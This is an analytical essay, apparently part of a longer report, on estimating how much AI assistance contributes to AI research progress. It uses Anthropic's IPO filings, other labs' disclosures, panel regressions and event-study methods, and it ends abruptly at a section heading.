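The growth-accounting example used invented cost shares because laboratories don't publish theirs. The closest real figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October 2026. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the results to the end of September. The accounts show clearly how much the company spends on computing, but give only a poor picture of what it uses the computing for.

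### Anthropic's compute bill

Compute and infrastructure is Anthropic's largest expense. It includes fees to cloud providers, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts it at $7.33 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by an investment research firm, gives $9.86 billion for the third quarter.

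These totals, together with the published growth rates and ratios, are enough to calculate the compute bill for each quarter since the start of 2025. For example, Sacra puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion, or 2.08 times the compute bill, so the bill was about $5.56 billion, which leaves $3.39 billion for the first quarter.

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Rise on previous quarter | Multiple of a year earlier |
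|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.94 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 1.39 | 48% | |
| Q3 2025 | 2.05 | 47% | |
| Q4 2025 | 2.95 | 44% | |
| Q1 2026 | 3.39 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.56 | 64% | 4.0 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.86 | 78% | 4.8 |

The rate is in line with Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. The estimate isn't an independent check on the rate, because Epoch AI's series runs to late 2026 and may already use the filing.

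METR dates the acceleration in Anthropic's capability index to October 2025. Total compute spending did not start growing faster then. Its annual growth was nearly fivefold between the first and third quarters of 2025 and just under fourfold over the next three quarters. The surge came in summer 2026, too late to explain the start of the acceleration. This fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although chips could have shifted from serving customers to research without changing total spending.

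The timing of the figures is fairly reliable because Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The expense therefore reflects the chips Anthropic can use, rather than its contracts, which it typically signs 12 to 18 months ahead.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease agreements at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, compared with compute costs of $21.8 billion in the twelve months before. If the capacity arrives on time, these commitments would roughly triple Anthropic's annual compute spending again.

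### Dollars and chips

Spending is a poor measure of compute when prices change. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The size of the premium is not public. If Anthropic bought no short-term capacity in the previous quarter, the 78% rise in spending bought only about 48% more compute at a 50% premium, or about 33% more at a 100% premium.

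Newer chips have the opposite effect, because they do more computation per dollar. Anthropic uses four families of chips, made or designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but doesn't disclose the split between them or how much power capacity they use. An outsider could estimate the amount of computation directly from either figure. Estimating it from spending instead requires a price index for AI research, which nobody has built.

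Two laboratories with equal computing power can report quite different compute costs, depending on whether they rent, buy or lease their chips. A laboratory that rents from a cloud provider records a fee for each period. One that buys the same chips pays at the start but records the cost over the years it expects to use them. Under some leases, part of the payment is recorded as interest rather than as an operating expense.

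Hindustan Times reports that leases Anthropic had signed but not yet begun, mostly for compute and infrastructure, rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026. If Anthropic accounts for these leases differently from its cloud contracts, some future changes in its reported compute spending will reflect the type of contract rather than the amount of computation.

### Training, research and internal use

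Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the first-half compute bill went to training, research and internal use. This is the total of $8.95 billion minus $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude. The same calculation gives $1.20 billion for the first half of 2025, so this part of the bill grew about 4.9-fold while the total grew 3.8-fold.

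The remainder combines training, experimental and research inference compute, which an attribution has to separate. It probably also includes compute for Claude's work for Anthropic's lawyers and sales staff. The same totals could result if research inference rose from $20 million to $1 billion between the two half-years, which would raise its share of this compute from under 2% to 17%, or if it rose from $100 million to $300 million, which would lower its share from 8% to 5%.

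Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 10 to 23% of research and development compute at other developers. If the share was the same at Anthropic, its final training runs cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That range is still too wide for growth accounting. The upper figure is 2.3 times the lower. At 6.5 ECI points per 2.7-fold rise in training compute, that difference corresponds to more than five points, about a third of the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8.

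Anthropic told investors that it cannot meet customer demand, so a chip is worth more to the company than it costs. According to its accounts, customers paid $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 for output that cost $2.38 billion to serve. After partner fees and marketing, each dollar spent on serving compute brought in about $5.50.

CNN Chile reports that Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. If it does this well, the last chip in research is worth about as much as the last chip serving customers. If each is worth 5.5 times its cost, staff's weight in the growth-accounting example falls from 30% to 7%, and AI assistance accounts for 23 to 31% of the growth in research effort instead of 18 to 25%. The multiple of 5.5 is probably too high for the last chip, because it is an average and Anthropic might have to cut prices to sell more.

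### Anthropic's staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies it had roughly 1,960 in September 2025. Headcount grew 2.7-fold while the quarterly compute bill grew 4.8-fold.

Both numbers are total headcounts, not counts of researchers. Over the same year, the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900, and Anthropic probably hired many people to sell to and support them. If research staff grew more slowly than the company, an analyst who uses total headcount will attribute too much progress to staff growth.

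The accounts also put an upper limit on what research staff cost. Total operating expenses (revenue plus the operating loss) were $16.98 billion for the first half of 2026. Subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships leaves about $11.4 billion for research and administration. At least $5.93 billion of this was compute, so no more than about $5.5 billion can have been spent on staff and everything else. Staff therefore accounted for at most about half of research costs.

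It was probably well below that. If Anthropic hired steadily, it averaged about 3,200 employees over the period, so $5.5 billion comes to $1.7 million per employee in six months. Salaries alone can't explain that much, and the total likely includes training data, legal costs and share awards. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, which leaves out share-based pay and some other items. Going by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), the adjusted result for the half-year is $2.3 billion better than the official one. Counting only cash salaries could therefore give a much lower staff share of costs than including share awards.

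For whole years, the same addition gives Anthropic total operating expenses of $0.59 billion in 2023, $3.37 billion in 2024 and $12.65 billion in 2025. Its research spending cannot have exceeded these totals. The 2025 total includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement, which raises that year's growth in expenses from 3.3-fold to 3.8-fold. Research spending alone grew faster, about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's reading of the filing.

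### Money raised and money spent

Funding rounds are a poor measure of research inputs. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September 2026 and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its operating losses since the start of 2023 total only about $13 billion.

Customers paid for most of Anthropic's operating expenses, which totaled about $51 billion from 2023 to September 2026, against revenue of about $38 billion. A regression that used funding as an input would count unspent money as if it had paid for experiments. The share sale would widen the gap between funding and spending. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares that the company itself is selling would raise about $59 billion before fees.

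Investment still matters, because suppliers would be unlikely to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with a company that might be unable to pay. It affects research later, when the chips arrive and their cost appears in compute spending.

### OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developers

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI comes from leaks and estimates, because the company has postponed its own listing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

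Those payments, about $17 billion, are almost twice the $9 billion that OpenAI was on course to spend on research and development compute that year. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT for its users on rented chips, so an analyst who used the Microsoft payments as a measure of research compute would overstate it badly.

OpenAI's finances are better documented for its early years, when it was a nonprofit and had to publish them. Whitfill and Wu could therefore use official figures for 2016 to 2018. The company has since become far larger and less open about what it pays its staff.

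Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose accounts combine AI research with Search, YouTube and the cloud business. DeepMind's British company files separate accounts, from which Whitfill and Wu took staff costs up to 2023. In that year Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, most of whose researchers worked outside Britain. The British accounts therefore cover only some of the people who now build Google's models. They are also a weak guide to compute, because Alphabet owns the chips and can decide what to charge a subsidiary for using them.

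xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which published its own prospectus before listing in June 2026. One of the most useful figures in that document is about a different laboratory. As Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes, SpaceX's filing revealed a contract under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for computing, months before Anthropic's own accounts became public. According to Tom's Hardware, payments under the deals between the two companies reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity.

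The contract also shows why the size of a company's data centres can be a misleading measure of the computing power it uses. Researchers can estimate a site's computing power from satellite images, building permits and electricity supply. But if the owner rents the chips to a rival, their computing power should count towards the rival's research inputs. An estimate for xAI that counted all of SpaceX's chips would include some that train Claude or serve Anthropic's customers.

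Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu used those filings to estimate how much of that spending goes to final training runs. Both companies let anyone download many of their models, so outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. They are among the best-documented developers, but their split between experiments and final runs may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Z.ai and MiniMax are followers, and a developer that can learn from others' published methods may need fewer experiments for each final run.

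### Staff's cost share at OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI in 2024 is the only case where public figures allow a rough estimate of how a frontier laboratory's costs divide between staff and compute, and the estimates differ widely. Whitfill's preferred figures are $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which make staff 41% of the total (0.7 ÷ 1.7). Epoch AI estimates that research and development compute, excluding the final training run, cost about $4.5 billion. With the same salary figure, that makes staff's share 13% (0.7 ÷ 5.2).

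Most of the difference comes from what counts as research. The press report behind the $1 billion treated training as a separate category, about three times as large. Epoch AI estimates that final runs cost only about $0.5 billion, so most of the training money must have gone to other runs, such as runs for models that OpenAI never released. Those runs count as experimental compute, so the 13% is closer to the share that growth accounting needs.

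The salary figure is also uncertain. It covers all employees, and share awards may have been worth as much as the salaries. The table shows how these choices affect the fraction of progress credited to AI if AI assistance works as extra labour. It assumes that staff and experimental compute both triple in a year and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, so labour's weight equals its cost share.

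| Costs counted | Staff's cost share | AI's share of research effort growth if AI doubles labour | The same if AI multiplies labour by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7bn salaries, $1bn research compute | 41% | 21% | 46% |
| $0.7bn salaries, $4.5bn research compute | 13% | 8% | 22% |
| Half of salaries, $4.5bn research compute | 7% | 4% | 13% |
| Salaries plus equal share awards, $4.5bn research compute | 24% | 13% | 33% |

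Broadening the definition of research compute, with no other change, cuts AI's share by more than half. Lowering the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.7 had a smaller effect in the earlier comparison. Better accounts for a single year would therefore improve the estimate of AI's share at least as much as a more precise elasticity within that range.

The staff share matters much less if AI assistance has its own cost share, as it did in the growth accounting. Staff and experimental compute then make up the rest of the budget, and when both grow at similar rates, the split between them hardly affects the total.

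### Research by AI

Anthropic's prospectus describes AI assistance mainly by the amount of code it produces. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Neither figure can be used as AI assistance's share of costs, because an agent might write most of the code using a small fraction of the chips, or use a large fraction to run long searches that end in a few changed lines.

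Even a laboratory with perfect records would have to decide what an hour of agent work costs. It could charge its researchers what the chips cost, or what a customer would have paid for the same output. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the customer price was almost seven times the serving cost. The customer price is arguably the better measure while customers are waiting for capacity, but then the laboratory should value its experimental compute in the same way, because using customer prices for agents alone would inflate AI's share.

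Training compute has also become harder to track. Epoch AI has only a lower bound for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Two models above that bound could still differ tenfold in training compute, which corresponds to about 15 ECI points.

### Why laboratories withhold the figures

Separating research from other work is difficult partly because both use the same resources. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving. The same chip might serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, and a coding agent can fix a customer-facing product and a training program within the same hour. Any split requires rules about what to count, though a company that allocates scarce chips every day must already have some.

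Competition is probably the stronger reason. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing, resell Claude and build rival models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own products. A breakdown of research compute would also show them how much Anthropic is investing in its next model. According to thezvi, who read the filing closely, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Research inference compute is the most direct measure of progress on that plan.

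Laboratories could publish much of what growth accounting needs without revealing prices or contracts. The method uses shares and growth rates, so each quarter a laboratory could report the percentage of its compute that went to final training runs, experiments, research inference and customers, along with an index of its total compute. It could report research staff as a share of all employees in the same way. An outside evaluator could check the numbers privately, as METR did with Anthropic's training compute.

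OpenAI reported that internal coding inference rose 100-fold as a share of its research compute over six months, but it did not report the final share. That figure would have removed most of the uncertainty about how much AI assistance added to research effort in that period.

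## Comparisons across laboratories

OpenAI's missing figure would improve the growth accounting for one company over half a year. It wouldn't solve the collinearity problem, because chips, staff and AI assistance would still rise together at that company. Records from several laboratories might help, since inputs grew faster at some than at others. If a laboratory added fewer chips than its rivals, had agents do more of its research and still kept pace, the agents would be a likely reason.

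Economists call data on the same laboratories over several periods a panel.

### A regression with laboratory and period effects

The regression for a single laboratory needs two additions, a constant for each laboratory and a constant for each period:

capability index = laboratory effect + period effect + a × log(training compute) + b × log(staff) + c × log(AI use) + error

The laboratory effect absorbs whatever stays constant at a laboratory, such as good engineering habits or an archive of text that nobody else has. It also absorbs fixed differences in definition. If one company counts all its employees as staff and another counts only researchers, the mismatch does not bias the comparison as long as the ratio of researchers to employees stays constant.

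The period effect absorbs anything that raised every laboratory's index by the same amount in a given period, such as a method that one team published and all the laboratories adopted.

The weights a, b and c then come from differences in growth between laboratories. If laboratories whose AI use grew faster than average also gained more points than average, after allowing for their compute and staff, the estimate of c is positive. The error term contains everything else that changed at one laboratory at one time, such as a lucky discovery or a new data contract. The estimate of c is reliable only if those changes are unrelated to changes in AI use.

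### 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a simpler version to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers owe their position to proprietary methods or to compute, so their equation has no term for staff or AI use:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

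The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and is corrected for guessing. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100%, so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The analysis uses three periods of nine to twelve months, estimates separate effects for ten major developers, and places the rest in three groups. The model effect is the error term.

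The period effect rises by 0.69 between the first period and the third. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods, in line with other estimates. But the second period's effect is already 0.70, so the regression shows no shared progress between the second period and the third.

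The 7.5 also depends heavily on which models the regression includes. The published coefficients for narrower samples give very different figures:

| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute than the median | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
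| Major developers, more compute than the median | 61 | 0.47 | 51 |

The figure of 2.2 is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The figure of 51 is high partly because the slope in its row is flat. When compute has a weaker effect, any given gain corresponds to a larger increase in compute.

Period effects can also miss progress that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, and a regression with a single slope may attribute part of that saving to compute. When Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope had changed, their estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. Scale-dependent innovations would produce a rise, but the standard error of the change was 0.19, so the test is inconclusive.

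Models from the same developer differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After controlling for developer, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as reasons. Errors in the compute figures would also widen the spread.

### Explained variance is not a causal share

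Mertens and colleagues use the Shapley average to divide the variation in scores among compute, period and developer. Each factor's share is the average amount of extra variation the regression explains when that factor is added. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation among the 809 models, and about 47% remains unexplained. Among the major developers, compute's share is 45%.

These percentages describe differences among the models in the sample, so they depend on how varied the sample is. If every developer had used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the variation, even though every model needs it. In this sample, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th. Shared progress explains only 3 to 10% of the variation, depending on the sample, largely because most of the differences are between models of the same period. AI assistance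 could therefore have greatly improved every later model and still explain only a small share of the variation.

### The 80 to 90% at the frontier

The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and used the equation to split each one's log-odds into parts. Compute accounted for 77% of the older model's log-odds and 88% of the newer one's.

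A percentage of this kind requires choosing a starting level of compute, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce the 77% and 88% if that level is 10^18 operations, but give 52% and 81% if it is 10^22.

The change between the two models doesn't depend on a starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. On these figures, compute accounts for more than the whole rise, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by its developer's standards.

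The figures imply that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 operations, nearly 5,000 times as many as Llama 2. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, but OpenAI publishes neither number. For 16 models, they used estimates by Alan D. Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect. He infers a model's size partly from its benchmark scores, so regressing scores on compute is somewhat circular. His estimates can still be accurate. For example, he estimated that Grok-3 had 3 trillion parameters, which matched the figure that xAI's chief executive later disclosed.

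For GPT-4.5, however, Epoch AI lists a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about 60 times lower. Epoch AI also estimates that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, they performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10^27.

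| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Log-odds credited to compute | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.9 | 115% |
| 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 (from the cluster) | 1.7 to 2.3 | 68–89% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's list) | 1.5 | 59% |

The table keeps the slope at 0.79. A new regression with lower compute for the largest closed models would probably give a steeper slope, which would raise the shares again.

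Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and report that compute still dominates. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, to which they assign 10^25.8 operations, the formula's result for all 671 billion of its parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek (2024) reports that the model activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, which lowers the figure about 18-fold, to 10^24.5. DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours support the lower figure, since its chips could not have performed 10^25.8 operations in that time even at their fastest 8-bit speed.

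The scores imply a rise of about 1.8 in log-odds from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. The analysis attributes 1.5 of that to compute, but with the corrected, lower figure and the same slope, compute would account for about 0.5, just over a quarter of the rise. The paper's claim that compute drove most frontier progress may still be right for GPT-4.5, but its main robustness check doesn't support the claim.

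The result also covers only models without reasoning. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. It also notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

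The sample's main limitation for estimating AI's share of progress is that it ends in March 2025, a month after Claude Code came out, so it covers almost none of the period of heavy agent use. At most it provides a baseline for how developers made progress before agents. Rerunning the same regression on later models wouldn't isolate the effect of AI assistance either, because the period effects would include the benefit of agents that everyone used, and a laboratory's model effects would include the benefit of its growing lead in using them.

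### Assistance that reaches every laboratory

Adding a term for AI use doesn't recover a benefit that all laboratories shared equally. Suppose two laboratories gain the following numbers of index points in a year:

| Source of the gain | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 10 | 7 |
| AI assistance | 4 | 4 |
| Other shared progress | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 13 |

An analyst sees only the totals and the growth in inputs. Even if the analyst knows that compute added 10 points at A and 7 at B, 6 points remain at each laboratory, and the period effect absorbs them. The records would look the same if AI assistance had contributed nothing and other shared progress had contributed all 6 points.

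Now suppose AI use grew tenfold at A but only by 78% at B, where it added 1 point instead of 4. B's total falls to 10, and A's lead is 3 points larger than compute explains. In natural logs, AI use grew by 2.30 at A and 0.58 at B, a difference of 1.72, so each log unit of growth adds 3 ÷ 1.72, or about 1.74 points. Multiplying this by A's growth of 2.30 gives 4 points, the correct figure for AI's contribution at A.

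The panel measures only the 3-point difference. Deriving the full 4 points from it requires assuming that every log unit of AI use has the same effect at both laboratories and that none of A's gain reached B.

Large differences between laboratories in their use of AI assistance may be uncommon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use and sell coding agents, and smaller developers that can't build their own can buy them. Laboratories' internal use could still differ considerably, because a laboratory can run unreleased models and give its researchers more compute than any customer would pay for.

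### A handful of laboratories

Perhaps five to ten companies train models near the frontier. If one laboratory out of five adopts AI agents early and then gains more than the others, this is only weak evidence that the agents helped, because the early adopter would come first by chance one time in five. If two of the five adopt early, they would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. More frequent data don't help much, since a laboratory's successive models share most of their methods and staff.

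The results from Mertens and colleagues have the same limitation. Their estimate of OpenAI's efficiency advantage over small developers is 0.81 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.69. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are equally imprecise, so the regression can't show that any of the three uses compute better than a small developer. The estimate for Microsoft, which has published the details of many small models, is 1.41, with a standard error of 0.09.

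The 41-fold spread between models can be used to estimate how much data a panel would need. If model effects follow a normal distribution, the spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log-odds. If agents doubled one laboratory's algorithmic efficiency, that would add 0.24 on that scale. The laboratory would have to release about 34 models before the change and 34 after for the estimated effect to be two standard errors from zero. The ten major developers averaged 12 models each over the whole sample. Flagship models probably vary less, because laboratories put more effort into them than into small or specialised ones, but laboratories also release far fewer of them.

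### Ideas that cross company lines

A panel regression attributes each laboratory's progress to its own inputs, but methods also spread between laboratories when researchers publish papers, change employers and study rival products. Suppose only laboratory A uses agents, which find methods worth 4 points, and laboratory B copies enough of them to gain 3. The regression would estimate an effect of 1 point, the difference between the two, although the agents added 4 points at A and 7 across both laboratories. These spillovers make AI assistance look less useful than it is, and the underestimate grows with the length of each period in the panel, because rivals have more time to copy.

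A developer can also train a weaker model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one, a technique called distillation. Laboratories often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

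If the accusation is correct, other companies' scores now partly reflect gains from Anthropic's chips, researchers and agents, which those companies didn't pay for. A regression would make those companies look unusually efficient. If they also began using agents more in the same months, the regression could attribute gains that came from Claude to their own agents.

The data that Mertens and colleagues used have a more ordinary version of this problem. Most of their scores came from one leaderboard, and they traced 770 of its models to only 211 base models, the originals that developers adapt. A small developer's entry may therefore be a modified version of a larger company's model and benefit from that company's methods. This makes small developers look more efficient than they are and understates the major developers' advantage.

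### Better laboratories have better assistants

A higher index leads to a stronger assistant, and this feedback also biases estimates from a panel of laboratories, because laboratory fixed effects remove permanent advantages but not a growing lead. At the earlier rate of 0.15 to 0.3 log units per index point, a lucky discovery that raised a laboratory's index by 5 points would also raise its quality-adjusted AI assistance by 0.75 to 1.5 log units. The regression estimate would then be 3 to 7 index points per log unit of AI assistance, even if the assistants had done nothing useful.

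Measuring only the quantity of AI use, such as agent hours, reduces the problem without removing it, because researchers use a good assistant more than a bad one. Using the previous period's assistance also helps only partly, because the better staff or data that put a laboratory ahead last quarter usually still contribute to its progress.

This bias exaggerates the effect of AI assistance, whereas spillovers make it look smaller. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so even a precise estimate from a panel could be too high or too low.

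### Differences that would be informative

The most useful comparison would be between laboratories with similar growth in compute and staff, but whose AI use grew at very different rates for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. For example, one company might have a security rule that keeps AI agents away from its training code, but still buy chips at the usual pace.

An analyst could get around the shortage of laboratories by comparing areas of research within each one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as in designing new architectures. The analyst could test whether progress sped up more in the first kind of work. A separate constant for each laboratory in each period would account for growth in chips and staff, as long as those inputs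 helped both kinds of work equally. As before, the comparison would miss any benefit that both areas shared. It would also mislead if agents freed engineers from one kind of work and managers moved them to the other.

No panel published by late 2026 appears to include AI use. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024 and count only human labour. The public figures on adoption since then don't form a consistent series, because companies report different measures. Google reports the share of its new code that AI generates, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives as 50%. Anthropic reports a share of merged code, and OpenAI reports growth factors but not levels. A share of code also stops being informative as it nears 100%, because agents can keep taking on more research when the share has little room to rise.

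Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would fill much of this gap. They think companies could fairly easily track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute among uses, and capital's share of research spending, and with somewhat more effort could record how researchers spend their time. Because some figures are commercially sensitive, they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates would protect the companies but hide the differences between laboratories that a panel regression depends on. To preserve those differences, whoever collected the reports would have to run the regression on each company's separate figures and publish only the result.

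## Before-and-after studies of coding agents at AI developers

Five or ten laboratories are too few for a convincing comparison, but one company may employ hundreds of engineers who start using coding agents at different times. In an event study, the analyst uses these differences by measuring time from the date each person, team or firm adopted agents, then comparing the change in adopters' output with the change among those who have not yet adopted.

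Suppose a team merges 100 code changes a month before it adopts an agent and 150 afterwards, while a team without the agent goes from 100 to 120 over the same months. The adopters gained 50, but 20 of that would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 30. With many teams and months, a regression does the same job:

log(output) = team effect + month effect + effect of having adopted k months ago + error

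An event study estimates a separate effect for each month k relative to adoption, with negative values of k for the months before it. The estimates for those earlier months should be close to zero. If adopters were already pulling ahead then, something other than the tool was helping them.

### What the comparison assumes

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the tool, the adopters' output would have changed by the same percentage as everyone else's. A flat trend before adoption supports this assumption but can't prove it. For example, a team that adopts an agent because it is about to start a big project may show a flat trend and then a jump in output that has little to do with the agent.

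The design also assumes that teams don't change their work in anticipation of getting an agent. If a team that normally runs ten experiments a month postpones two of them until its agent arrives, it runs eight in the last month before adoption and twelve in the first month after. Output then appears to rise by half even if the agent had no effect.

Finally, nothing else that affects the adopters' output must change on the same date. If a team gets an agent and twice as many chips in the same week, the study measures their combined effect.

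### When teams adopt at different times

A regression that estimates a single adoption effect can give a badly wrong answer when the benefit grows over time. In a hypothetical case, an agent adds 2 merged changes in a team's first month of use and 6 in its second, and everything else stays the same.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, adopts in month 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Team B, adopts in month 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

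The regression averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, A's gain is 2 changes larger than B's, which is the correct estimate of the effect. Between months 2 and 3, B adopts an agent and gains 2, but A gains 4 because its agent is becoming more useful. Since A serves as the comparison group, the estimated effect of B's adoption is −2 changes. The average of the two estimates is zero.

In 2021 the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published an estimator that avoids this. It groups teams by the month they adopted an agent and estimates the agent's effect on each group in each later month by comparing the group only with teams that have not yet adopted one. It then averages these estimates. In the table, it uses only the first comparison and gives the correct estimate of 2 for month 2. It gives no estimate for month 3 because every team has an agent by then.

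### Anthropic's own series

The best-known figures from inside an AI developer have no comparison group. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it.

Output per engineer at Anthropic began to climb only when Claude could run code itself, which is good evidence that agents caused much of the increase. But every part of the company could use Claude, so there was no comparison group of engineers without it. Developers elsewhere can't serve as one, because they were adopting agents too. Commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, rose from about one billion in 2025 to a pace of 14 billion a year by mid-2026. Anthropic was also hiring quickly and selling to many more customers, which changes who writes code and what it is for.

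Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its later prospectus gives a 45-fold figure for the third quarter, but this is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise. It may therefore not be comparable with the eightfold figure, which is for the typical engineer. If the two are comparable, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in three months, far faster than any published measure of the company's capability.

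An earlier study by Anthropic (2025) reports a result closer to that of an event study. Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review before being added to the shared codebase. If pull requests had already been growing by 3% a month, six months of that trend would have raised them by 19%, leaving an effect of about 40%. Lines of code were flat before 2025, which makes a large earlier trend unlikely, but the whole organisation adopted the tool, so there is no comparison group of engineers without it.

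Some of the extra work is probably less valuable than the work staff would have done anyway. In the same study, 132 engineers and researchers estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes help customers but don't necessarily improve the next model.

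### A company that set out to double its output

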